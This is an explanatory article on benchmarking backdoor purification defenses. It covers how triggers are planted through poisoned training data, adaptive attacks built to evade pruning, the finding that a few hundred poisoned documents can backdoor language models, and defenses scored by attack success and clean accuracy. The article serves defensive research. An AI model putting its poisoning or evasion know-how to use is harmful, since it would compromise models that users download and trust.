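# Benchmarking backdoor purification defenses on attack success and clean accuracy

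## Backdoors, purification and the two numbers used to judge it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The model works as expected on all other inputs, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor. One response is purification, in which the user edits the trained model's weights or structure to try to remove any backdoor it may contain while keeping its normal abilities. Researchers have published many purification methods and usually compare them on two numbers: how often the trigger still works after the edit, and how accurate the model remains on ordinary inputs.

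### How a backdoor gets in

The standard small example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used an ordinary network that classified a common set of handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The researchers copied randomly chosen training images and added one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the real images. They gave the copies a false label, such as "1" for every marked 7, added them to the training set and retrained the network. The retrained network still classified unmarked digits by their shape, but it gave the false label when the pixel was present. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of marked images. Its error rate on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the original network's, and in some cases slightly below it.

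They repeated the exercise with a detector for American road signs and a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector classified more than 90% of the stop signs carrying the square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The pixel and the yellow square are triggers, and the class that the attacker wants to see (here "1", or "speed limit") is the target class. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, write the act of stamping a trigger $r$ onto an image $x$ as

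$$x \oplus r = (1-m)\odot\big[(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,p(x)\big] + m \odot x$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 at each pixel that stays as it was and 0 where the trigger goes, $p(x)$ is the trigger's pattern, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the pattern covers what lies beneath. With $\alpha = 1$ and a mask that opens only one corner, the result is a sticker. With a small $\alpha$ and a mask that opens the whole picture, it is a faint overlay that a person may not notice. The attacker then looks for model weights $\theta$ that make the following sum small over the training data:

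$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x \oplus r),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers, $t$ is the target class and $y$ is the true label. The first term is small when the model assigns triggered images to the target class, the second is small when it classifies clean images correctly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The defender measures the same two outcomes as attack success, which should be low, and clean accuracy, which should be high.

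The digit attack is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images. A 7 labeled "1" is easy to spot on inspection. In a clean-label attack, the attacker stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples but considers them more realistic. For instance, many people can submit files to a malware database, but antivirus software assigns the labels.

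The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. Benchmarks commonly use rates from 0.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, that is 50 to 5,000 images. The rate can mislead for very large models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Because the number of poisoned documents predicted success better than their percentage did, a poisoning rate from CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to how much an attacker would have to plant in a web-scale corpus.

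The attacks described so far require only tampered data, but some attackers also control the training run. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit that runs many attacks against many defenses, treats the two kinds separately. An attacker who controls training can change the learning rate, set weights by hand, or tune the trigger and the weights together. Anyone who downloads a model or pays a third party to train one is exposed to this kind of attacker. In Gu and colleagues' account, the user's only safeguard is to measure the model's accuracy on held-out images and accept the model if its accuracy clears a threshold. A backdoored model passes this test because the held-out images are all clean.

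### What the defender has to work with

Most purification research assumes a defender who has downloaded a checkpoint, meaning the saved weights of a trained model. The defender cannot see the training data, does not know whether the model contains a backdoor, and has a small amount of trusted data, called the clean-data budget. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, use this setup and allow the defender 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Purification only makes sense if the budget is small, because a defender with enough data would do better to discard the suspect checkpoint and train a new model from scratch. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explicitly states that the defender has too little data to do so.

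People seldom run a downloaded model unchanged, but a backdoor can survive retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored American sign network on clean Swedish signs. The resulting classifier was right on 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% when the same procedure started from a clean network. The backdoor had weakened, but it still reduced accuracy on triggered images.

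Downloading model checkpoints is common, but neither of the two sources discussed here gives a base rate for backdoored ones. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious ones. Those five carried malware in their files and prompt templates, not backdoors in their weights. NIST describes poisoning as hard to carry out in the real world, and the cases it lists (a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service) all involve systems that kept updating on incoming data.

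The missing base rate matters for benchmarks, because a cautious user will purify models that were clean all along. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, put the expected loss of accuracy at

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{def}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the checkpoint is backdoored, $c_{\text{clean}}$ is what the method costs a clean model and $c_{\text{def}}$ is what it costs a backdoored one. Benchmarks print the case $p = 1$. They hand each defense a victim model, one that the researchers have backdoored themselves, and measure what comes back.

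### What purification is not

Several neighbouring tasks share purification's vocabulary, and their results do not belong in the same table.

Filtering means searching a training set for poisoned examples before or during training. *SCR (2026)*, for example, assumes that the defender has the full training data and chooses how to train the model. Someone who downloads a checkpoint has neither that data nor control over training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) calls the first defender a model trainer and the second a model recipient.

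Detection only determines whether a model has a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner that does this for language models with public weights. In NIST's scheme, detection comes first, followed by repair through pruning, retraining or fine-tuning. Some purification methods follow this order and leave a model unchanged if they detect no backdoor, but many others modify every model they are given.

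Screening acts on inputs while the model is running. *ODPure* (2026) lets the defender only send inputs and read outputs, which leaves the weights and the backdoor unchanged, although its subtitle includes the word "purification".

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 defense papers and found that nearly 60% work on a model after training, counting detection as well as removal. The survey regards this stage as the worst case for a defender because the attack has already succeeded, and suggests that the field neglects earlier stages where a defense might do more. That criticism is fair for people who train their own models, but someone who receives a trained model can only defend it after training.

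### The measures

Let $D$ be a test set of inputs $x$ with true classes $y$, and let $D_{\neq t}$ be the part of it whose true class is not the target class $t$. For a model $f$,

$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D : f(x)=y\}}{|D|}$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\neq t} : f(x\oplus r)=t\}}{|D_{\neq t}|}$$

$$\text{Robust accuracy} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\neq t} : f(x\oplus r)=y\}}{|D_{\neq t}|}$$

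The attack success rate (ASR) that remains after purification is called the residual ASR. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class.

This example uses a test set the size of CIFAR-10's, with 10,000 images split evenly among ten classes, and class 0 is the target. Clean accuracy uses all 10,000 images. The other two measures use the 9,000 images from classes 1 to 9, with the trigger added to each. The counts below are invented, but the first two rows are typical of what papers report.

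| Model | Clean images correct, of 10,000 | Triggered images put in class 0, of 9,000 | Triggered images put in true class, of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, untouched | 9,350 (clean accuracy 93.5%) | 8,910 (ASR 99.0%) | 45 (robust accuracy 0.5%) |
| Victim after purification | 9,200 (92.0%) | 270 (3.0%) | 7,650 (85.0%) |
| Model that answers "class 3" to everything | 1,000 (10.0%) | 0 (0.0%) | 1,000 (11.1%) |

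The ASR calculation leaves out the 1,000 class-0 images because class 0 is the correct answer for them, so that answer doesn't show whether the trigger had any effect. If the purified model classifies 920 of them correctly, including them would raise its ASR from 3.0% to 11.9%. Even a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10%. Wu and colleagues note that ASR and robust accuracy can never add up to more than 1, which holds only if no image can count towards both, as a correctly classified class-0 image would. Wu and Wang state that they remove target-class images. Abad and colleagues define ASR as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs, which leaves unclear whether target-class images count. On a ten-class dataset, the choice can change a good result by nearly ten percentage points.

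Even with the exclusion, a clean model has an ASR above zero, because some of its mistakes fall in the target class by chance. If it misclassifies 8% of images, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, its ASR is about 0.9%. The CIFAR-10 models that Xu and colleagues accepted as clean scored between 0.6% and 4.5%. A purified model with an ASR of 2% may therefore have no backdoor left.

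ASR is not enough on its own, as the last row of the table shows. A model that answers "class 3" to everything has a perfect score against the attack but is useless. Xu and colleagues likewise argue that any limit on residual ASR needs a minimum accuracy beside it, because a defense can meet the limit by destroying the model's accuracy. Clean accuracy is not enough on its own either, since a defender who does nothing loses no accuracy but leaves in place a trigger that works 99% of the time.

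Real methods fall between these extremes, and changing one setting can change both numbers substantially. Wu and Wang fine-tuned a victim model, meaning they trained it a little further, on 500 clean images. The model's trigger was an overlay blended into the whole picture, and it started at 94.82% clean accuracy and 100% ASR. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 left it at 92.12% clean accuracy and 47.17% ASR. Doubling the learning rate brought ASR down to 10.20% and clean accuracy down to 88.98%. Which learning rate looks better therefore depends on which number is used to judge it.

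Robust accuracy can reveal a failure that ASR and clean accuracy can miss. After purification, a network may no longer classify a triggered stop sign as a speed limit, but may classify it as a warning sign instead. ASR counts this as a success for the defense, though the car still does not stop. Some attacks also have no target class, so ASR as defined above does not apply to them. In one version of the road-sign attack, Gu and colleagues relabelled each triggered sign with a random wrong class. They therefore reported accuracy on triggered signs, which was 1.3%, against 82.0% for a network without the backdoor.

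The terms "ASR" and "clean accuracy" fit models that write text less well. One of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied makes a language model switch from English to German. ASR there is the share of triggered outputs that switch, which is close to its meaning for image models. Their "clean accuracy", however, is the share of untriggered outputs that do not switch. It measures only how often the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, so a model that had lost most of its knowledge could still score 100%.

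## The attacks and purification methods that benchmarks compare

The same attacks and defenses recur from one benchmark to the next. Most purification methods assume something about what a trigger looks like or where in the network the backdoor sits, and they tend to fail against attacks that violate that assumption.

### What each trigger does

The table follows the classification of eight common attacks by Wu and colleagues.

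| Attack | What the trigger does to an image | Same pattern on every image? | Labels of poisoned images | Attacker must control training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Covers a small area with a patch | Yes | Changed | No |
| Blended | Mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image | Yes | Changed | No |
| SIG | Adds faint wave-shaped stripes | Yes | Correct | No |
| Label-consistent (LC) | Adds a small patch after the attacker has obscured the subject | Yes | Correct | No |
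| LF | Adds a faint low-frequency pattern, one that varies smoothly and has no sharp edges | Yes | Changed | No |
| SSBA | Adds an invisible pattern | No | Changed | No |
| Input-Aware | Adds a visible pattern made for that image | No | Changed | Yes |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | No | Changed | Yes |

Names vary between papers. The label-consistent attack also appears as CL, CLB or CLA, and Input-Aware as IAB.

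In clean-label attacks such as SIG and the label-consistent attack, every poisoned picture really belongs to the target class, so a network can learn the class from the picture and ignore the trigger. Dirty-label attacks do not have this problem. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, explain that clean-label attacks damage the subject of the picture so that the trigger becomes the more useful clue to the label.

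SSBA, Input-Aware and WaNet are also hard to defend against because their triggers differ from image to image, so a defender who recovers the trigger from one image cannot simply look for it in the next. WaNet moves the image's existing content instead of adding a pattern, so the pixels that change depend on the picture. Papers disagree about how to classify LF. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) groups it with the attacks that use a different trigger for each image, while Wu and colleagues describe it as using one fixed pattern.

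Latent Backdoor and IMC differ from these eight in what the attacker optimises. A downloaded image model usually consists of a feature extractor $g$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier on top, which the user often replaces. As Pang and colleagues describe it, the Latent Backdoor attacker ignores the classifier and trains $g$ to make

$$\Delta\big(g(x\oplus r),\,\phi_t\big)$$

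small, where $\phi_t$ is the average output of $g$ for images of the target class and $\Delta$ measures the distance between the two. Triggered images then land where images of the target class land, and a new classifier that recognises the target class will usually accept them too. IMC, short for input-model co-optimization, adjusts the trigger and the weights together, where BadNets fixes the trigger and trains only the weights. The extra freedom lets the attacker pursue further goals, such as surviving fine-tuning or evading a known defense.

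Pang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of backdoored CIFAR-10 models to see which attacks still worked afterward. The attack success rate of BadNets fell from 72.4% to 30.4%, while that of Latent Backdoor fell only from 100% to 95.3% and that of IMC from 100% to 88.7%.

### Fine-tuning and why it often fails

Fine-tuning on clean images is the simplest purification method. The defender hopes that the backdoor will fade without poisoned images to reinforce it. The strength of the fine-tuning depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

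Zhu and colleagues studied a case where fine-tuning failed. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with the Blended trigger, trained a network on it, and fine-tuned the network for 100 passes on 5% of the clean training data. ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and the weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed. Their explanation is that the backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so the loss on those images is close to its minimum and training on them barely changes the weights.

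*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) had proposed a different explanation, that the backdoor occupies neurons that are dormant (output zero) on clean inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, only changes the weights of neurons that some training input activates, so training on clean images leaves the backdoor neurons unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues' measurements favour their own account over dormancy alone. The gradients were tiny for all 512 neurons in the layer, and about as tiny for neurons unrelated to the backdoor as for those most involved in it. If dormancy were the full explanation, the backdoor neurons should have differed from the rest. But Zhu and colleagues measured only one attack on one batch of 256 images, and the explanation may depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned six backdoored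 models for a single pass on clean images. ASR stayed above 93% on the four BadNets models but dropped to 10.91% and 0% on two face-recognition models backdoored with the Trojan attack. That attack designs its trigger to excite a few chosen neurons, and Wang and colleagues suggest that resetting a few neurons was enough to disable the backdoor.

The other methods remove neurons, train the model to resist a substitute for the trigger, or change the weights more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

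### Removing neurons

Fine-pruning follows from the dormant-neuron account. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. After each removal, the defender measures accuracy on clean validation images, and stops pruning once accuracy has fallen by a set amount. This allowed drop is the main setting that controls the strength of the defense. The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean data to recover some of the lost accuracy.

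Liu and colleagues pruned a speech network that recognises spoken digits and began with 99% clean accuracy and 77% ASR. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered recordings, so removing them changed nothing. The next responded to the trigger but not to clean speech, so ASR fell steeply while clean accuracy held steady. Eventually the pruning reached neurons used to recognise clean speech, and clean accuracy began to fall too. When it had dropped by about 4%, ASR was 13%.

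In the three networks tested, ASR fell steeply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't observe this fall. They can only watch accuracy, prune until it drops, and trust that the backdoor has already been removed.

Liu and colleagues built an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense, to evade pruning. The attacker first prunes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restores the dormant neurons as decoys. The defender's pruning removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor in place. On the speech network, reducing ASR to 13% by pruning alone lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. Fine-tuning on clean data helps because it can alter a backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary speech recognition. Pruning and fine-tuning together reduced ASR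 to 2% for the ordinary attack and 0% for the adaptive one.

Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) selects neurons to prune by their sensitivity rather than their dormancy. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited proportion, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks failed sooner than clean ones, and they assigned most of the images they misclassified to the target class, even though no trigger was present. Wu and Wang attribute this to dormant backdoor neurons, which they say a small change can activate.

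ANP looks for neurons whose removal makes the network stable under such pushes. It gives each neuron a mask value $m$ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean data, $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, and $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the pushes applied to them. The first term rewards clean accuracy and the second rewards stability. Three settings control the strength: the size of the push $\epsilon$, the balance $\alpha$ between the terms, and the threshold below which the defender deletes a neuron. Wu and Wang used 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Five hundred clean images are enough because the method fits only one mask value per neuron. The ResNet-18 network they used has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights.

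They also reported how many neurons ANP removed from a model backdoored with the Blended attack when they kept $\epsilon$ at 0.1 and used more steps to find the worst-case perturbation. Each row below the first is a separate run.

| Neurons removed, of 4,810 | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.82% |
| 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 188 | 13.40% | 93.07% |
| 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 259 | 0.90% | 92.72% |

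Between the runs that removed 159 and 188 neurons, ASR fell by more than 50 points and clean accuracy by about half a point. Past 235 neurons, ASR was already close to zero, and accuracy kept falling. But the outcome doesn't depend only on the number of neurons removed. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, one run removed 296 neurons and still left ASR at 31.34%. Wu and Wang attribute this to the large perturbation, which makes many harmless neurons look sensitive too, so the method can no longer tell them apart from the backdoor neurons.

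### Training against a substitute trigger

A defender who knew the trigger could stamp it on clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the model to ignore it. Neural Cleanse tries to recover the trigger from the model. Wang and colleagues treat a backdoor as a shortcut: in a clean model, pushing every image into one class takes a large change, while in a backdoored model a small patch does it for the target class. For each class $t$ they search for the smallest patch that works, by solving

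$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images $x$. Here $\Delta$ is the patch's pattern, $m$ marks where it covers the image, and $|m|$ is its size. Their program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still moves more than 99% of images into the class.

The search yields one patch per class. If one patch is far smaller than the rest, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor and that the patch's class is the target. Wang and colleagues measure how far each patch size is from the median, then divide that by the typical distance, scaled by a constant. They flag a class when the result exceeds 2, and if no class is flagged, the method leaves the model unchanged.

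To repair the models, Wang and colleagues took 10% of the clean training data in most of their tests, stamped the recovered patch on a fifth of those images without changing the labels, and trained for one pass. This cut ASR to 6.7% or less on all six victim models. They also tried pruning the neurons that responded most to the recovered patch. On German traffic signs, removing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought ASR close to zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Oddly, the 1% of neurons that responded most were enough to trigger the backdoor on their own. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since other neurons can carry the signal once the top ones are gone.

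Neural Cleanse's weakness is its assumption that the trigger is small. On the same 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, detection failed once the patch grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, because the recovered patch was then no smaller than those for classes the attack did not target. A trigger that covers the whole image violates the assumption even more. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the Neural Cleanse figures for LF, SSBA and WaNet match those of the undefended model to two decimal places, probably because the search flagged no class and the program returned the model unchanged.

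The method is also slow when there are many classes. A full search took 5.2 hours for a network that recognises 1,283 faces, though stopping unpromising searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

I-BAU does without the class-by-class search. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write purification as a contest over a single change $\delta$ to the image:

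$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner step finds the single change, no larger than $C$, that does the most damage when added to every clean image. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ until that change does little harm. The defender doesn't need to know the target class, because the inner step only pushes images away from their correct labels. Zeng and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse and similar methods are a special case in which the defender finds the trigger once and then trains against it.

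The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between the two steps, but when they tried this 20 times, ASR fell slowly and erratically and varied widely between runs. I-BAU therefore uses a fuller gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta H(\delta,\theta)+\big(\nabla_\theta\,\delta(\theta)\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H(\delta,\theta)$$

Plain alternation uses only the first term. The second term accounts for how the worst change shifts with the weights. It would be zero if the inner search always reached an exact peak of the loss, but in practice the search does not.

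The bound $C$ and the number of rounds set the method's strength. Zeng and colleagues found that a large $C$ did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy, and that the method still worked with only 100 clean images. The method assumes that a single pattern triggers the backdoor when added to any image, which is true of BadNets and Blended but not of Input-Aware or WaNet.

Wei and colleagues developed shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) partly in response to this limit. SAU gives each image its own change $\epsilon_i$ from a set of allowed changes. An image altered by a trigger, even by warping, equals the original plus some difference. If the allowed set includes that difference, a model that resists every allowed change also resists the trigger.

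Training a model to resist every allowed change is known as adversarial training, and it is a blunt tool here. In Wei and colleagues' test on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it cost a good deal of clean accuracy while ASR fluctuated. They argue that most of the effort goes to waste. Suppose a triggered image fooled the victim and still fools the repaired model. Both models must then put it in the target class, which means that

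$$f_{\text{repaired}}(x+\epsilon)=f_{\text{victim}}(x+\epsilon)\neq y$$

A change to an image can be a working trigger only if it fools both the victim model and the model being purified into giving the same wrong label. SAU searches for such changes and trains the model being purified until it either classifies the altered image correctly or at least disagrees with the victim about it.

The second outcome lowers ASR even if the repaired model still misclassifies the image, so robust accuracy is especially worth checking for this method. SAU needs a small clean dataset, and its strength depends on the size of the allowed changes and how much weight the defender gives to removing the backdoor relative to keeping clean accuracy.

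### Moving the weights further

Neural attention distillation (NAD), FT-SAM and FST also fine-tune the backdoored model on clean images, but they add to the training objective so that the weights move out of the region where they started.

For NAD, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, begin by fine-tuning a copy of the victim on 5% of the clean training data. This copy becomes the teacher. They then train the original victim, the student, to match the teacher's attention maps. An attention map $A$ shows where in the image a layer responds most strongly; Li and colleagues compute it by squaring the activations and adding them up across the layer's channels. The student's loss is

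$$\ell\big(f_S(x),y\big)+\beta\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{A_T^l(x)}{\|A_T^l(x)\|_2}-\frac{A_S^l(x)}{\|A_S^l(x)\|_2}\right\|_2$$

where $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student and $l$ runs over groups of layers. The assumption is that a backdoor shows up as misplaced attention inside the network and that fine-tuning has partly corrected this in the teacher.

NAD works surprisingly well given that its teacher comes from fine-tuning, which often fails. Against Blended, fine-tuning alone left ASR at 36.60%, while NAD brought it down to 4.04%. The experiment favors NAD, though, because Li and colleagues chose a different $\beta$, the weight that controls the method's strength, for each attack. Someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't know which attack, if any, they are facing.

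FT-SAM, from Zhu and colleagues, starts from their observation that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights. It uses sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ L(w+\epsilon)$$

For each batch of clean images, FT-SAM finds a small shift $\epsilon$ of the weights that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the shifted position, and applies that gradient to the original weights. $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute sizes, so a weight twice as large can move twice as far for the same share of the budget $\rho$, which sets the method's strength. The shifts therefore fall mostly on large weights, where Zhu and colleagues expect the backdoor to be. On the Blended victim whose ASR stayed at 82.22% after ordinary fine-tuning, FT-SAM lowered ASR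 to 4.91% with almost the same clean accuracy, using the same 5% of clean data.

Like ANP, FT-SAM perturbs the weights to expose the backdoor. ANP then deletes whole neurons and leaves the remaining weights unchanged, while FT-SAM retrains all the weights without deleting any neurons.

Feature shift tuning (FST) concentrates on the final classifier. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) starts from the idea that purification should separate the features of triggered images from those of clean ones. A defender cannot do this directly, because producing the triggered features would require the trigger. FST therefore pushes the classifier's weights $w$ away from the values $w^{\text{ori}}$ that they had in the victim:

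$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(f(w;\phi(\theta;x)),\,y\big)+\alpha\,\langle w,\,w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature extractor with weights $\theta$, and the inner product $\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$ is large when the new classifier points in the same direction as the original. As the classifier moves away from the original, the features have to change too so that clean images are still classified correctly. This change should break the link between the trigger and the target class, since no clean image helps to rebuild it. FST needs only a small clean dataset, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly it pushes the classifier away from the original.

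*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer methods that extend these ideas. D3 pushes all the model's weights away from those of the backdoored model, whereas FST pushes only the classifier's. TSBD trains the model to unlearn clean data and uses the resulting weight changes to identify the parameters behind the backdoor. It then resets those parameters and fine-tunes the model.

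### Defenses that need the training data

Some tables also include anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and Metasift, which solve a different problem. Networks usually fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and ABL uses this difference. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the defender trains on the suspect dataset, picks out the examples whose loss drops unusually early, and trains the model to unlearn them. Metasift searches a poisoned dataset for a subset that is safe to use as clean data. Both methods need the poisoned dataset, which does not come with a checkpoint.

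Benchmarks list defenses that need the training data, such as ABL and Metasift, beside purification methods because both produce a model with an ASR and a clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' toolkit runs ABL on the same attacks as fine-tuning or ANP and records which inputs each defense requires. Zhu and colleagues put ABL in the same results table as methods that start from a finished model. Pang and colleagues leave out defenses that purge the training data, because their benchmark concerns people who reuse or outsource models. A reader choosing a defense for a downloaded checkpoint can skip the ABL and Metasift entries, regardless of their results.

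## Scores and trade-off curves: combining attack success with clean accuracy

Most purification methods have a strength setting, and turning it up usually lowers both ASR and clean accuracy. Ranking two defenses therefore requires deciding how much accuracy a given fall in ASR is worth. Some benchmarks combine the two numbers into one score, while others set a limit on one and compare defenses on the other. The choice of method can change which defense ranks higher.

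### Reporting the two changes separately

Pang and colleagues do not combine the numbers. They report an attack rate deduction (ARD) and a clean accuracy drop (CAD):

$$\text{ARD}=\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}},\qquad \text{CAD}=\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}$$

A good defense has a large ARD and a CAD near zero. CAD can also mean the accuracy lost when an attacker plants the backdoor, which is the difference in accuracy between a clean model and a backdoored one before any defense.

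ARD is also limited, because it doesn't measure the ASR that remains after the defense. In Pang and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning lowered the ASR of BadNets by 82.9 points, from 93.3% to 10.4%, and that of the Trojan attack by 86.5 points, from 99.9% to 13.4%. Trojan had the larger drop but also the higher residual ASR.

### The defense effectiveness rating

Zhu and colleagues proposed the defense effectiveness rating (DER) in their FT-SAM paper, and Wu and colleagues adopted it for BackdoorBench:

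$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{Acc}})+1}{2}$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy, written as fractions. The score runs from 0 to 1. A defense scores 1 if it cuts ASR from 100% to zero without reducing clean accuracy, and 0 if it cuts clean accuracy from 100% to zero and leaves ASR unchanged.

Suppose a victim starts with 92% clean accuracy and 98% ASR. Four possible outcomes score as follows.

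| Outcome | Clean accuracy | ASR | Calculation | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92% | 98% | (0 − 0 + 1) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Good repair | 90% | 3% | (0.95 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 | 0.965 |
| Costly repair | 72% | 3% | (0.95 − 0.20 + 1) / 2 | 0.875 |
| Ruined model that guesses at random | 10% | 10% | (0.88 − 0.82 + 1) / 2 | 0.53 |

The costly repair loses more than a fifth of the model's accuracy and still scores 0.875, which would look respectable in most tables. The reason is easier to see with the terms rearranged. As long as neither number rises,

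$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big[(\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}})+(1+\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{before}})\big]$$

The second bracket depends only on the victim, so for a given victim DER ranks defenses by clean accuracy minus residual ASR, and a point of one counts as much as a point of the other. A repair that kept the full 92% clean accuracy but left ASR at 23% would also score 0.875. Few users would value those two models equally. Someone sorting holiday photographs would probably choose the more accurate one, since an attack is unlikely, while the maker of a road-sign detector might accept neither.

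This trade-off produces some odd rankings. On Tiny ImageNet, ANP reduced the ASR of Zhu and colleagues' WaNet victim model from 96.50% to zero, but it also cut clean accuracy nearly in half, from 57.81% to 30.34%. ANP still received a DER of 0.845 for this result.

The ruined model in the table scores slightly above doing nothing because its ASR fell by more than its accuracy. This advantage grows on harder datasets, where the victim has less accuracy to lose. Zhu and colleagues' eight Tiny ImageNet victims average 56.35% clean accuracy and 89.64% ASR. A defense that reduced all eight to random guessing among the 200 classes would average a DER of about 0.67. I-BAU, a real method, scored 0.626 on the same victims. It did poorly at removing the backdoors, leaving an average ASR of 60.54%, but its models still worked, with an average clean accuracy of 52.42%.

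Abad and colleagues tested defenses against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, on CIFAR-100. The methods with the lowest ASR achieved it by ruining the model, cutting clean accuracy to single digits.

The two "max" terms cause a different problem because they replace any rise in accuracy or ASR with zero. Zhu and colleagues justify this by saying that such rises are rare, but their own CIFAR-10 results suggest otherwise, at least for accuracy. Averaged over ten attacks, plain fine-tuning raised it from 91.24% to 91.83%. Clipping these rises changes which defense scores higher on the victim of the label-consistent attack, which started at 84.55% clean accuracy and 99.93% ASR. ANP left the model at 82.55% and 0.18%, and FT-SAM left it at 90.72% and 3.52%. ANP gets the higher DER, 0.989 against 0.982, because the score ignores FT-SAM's six-point accuracy gain. Without clipping, FT-SAM would win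 with 1.013, but DER would no longer stay between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues found accuracy gains hidden in this way in 13 of 15 BackdoorBench leaderboard entries for three under-trained victims, and two defense papers base claims of no accuracy loss on victims of that kind.

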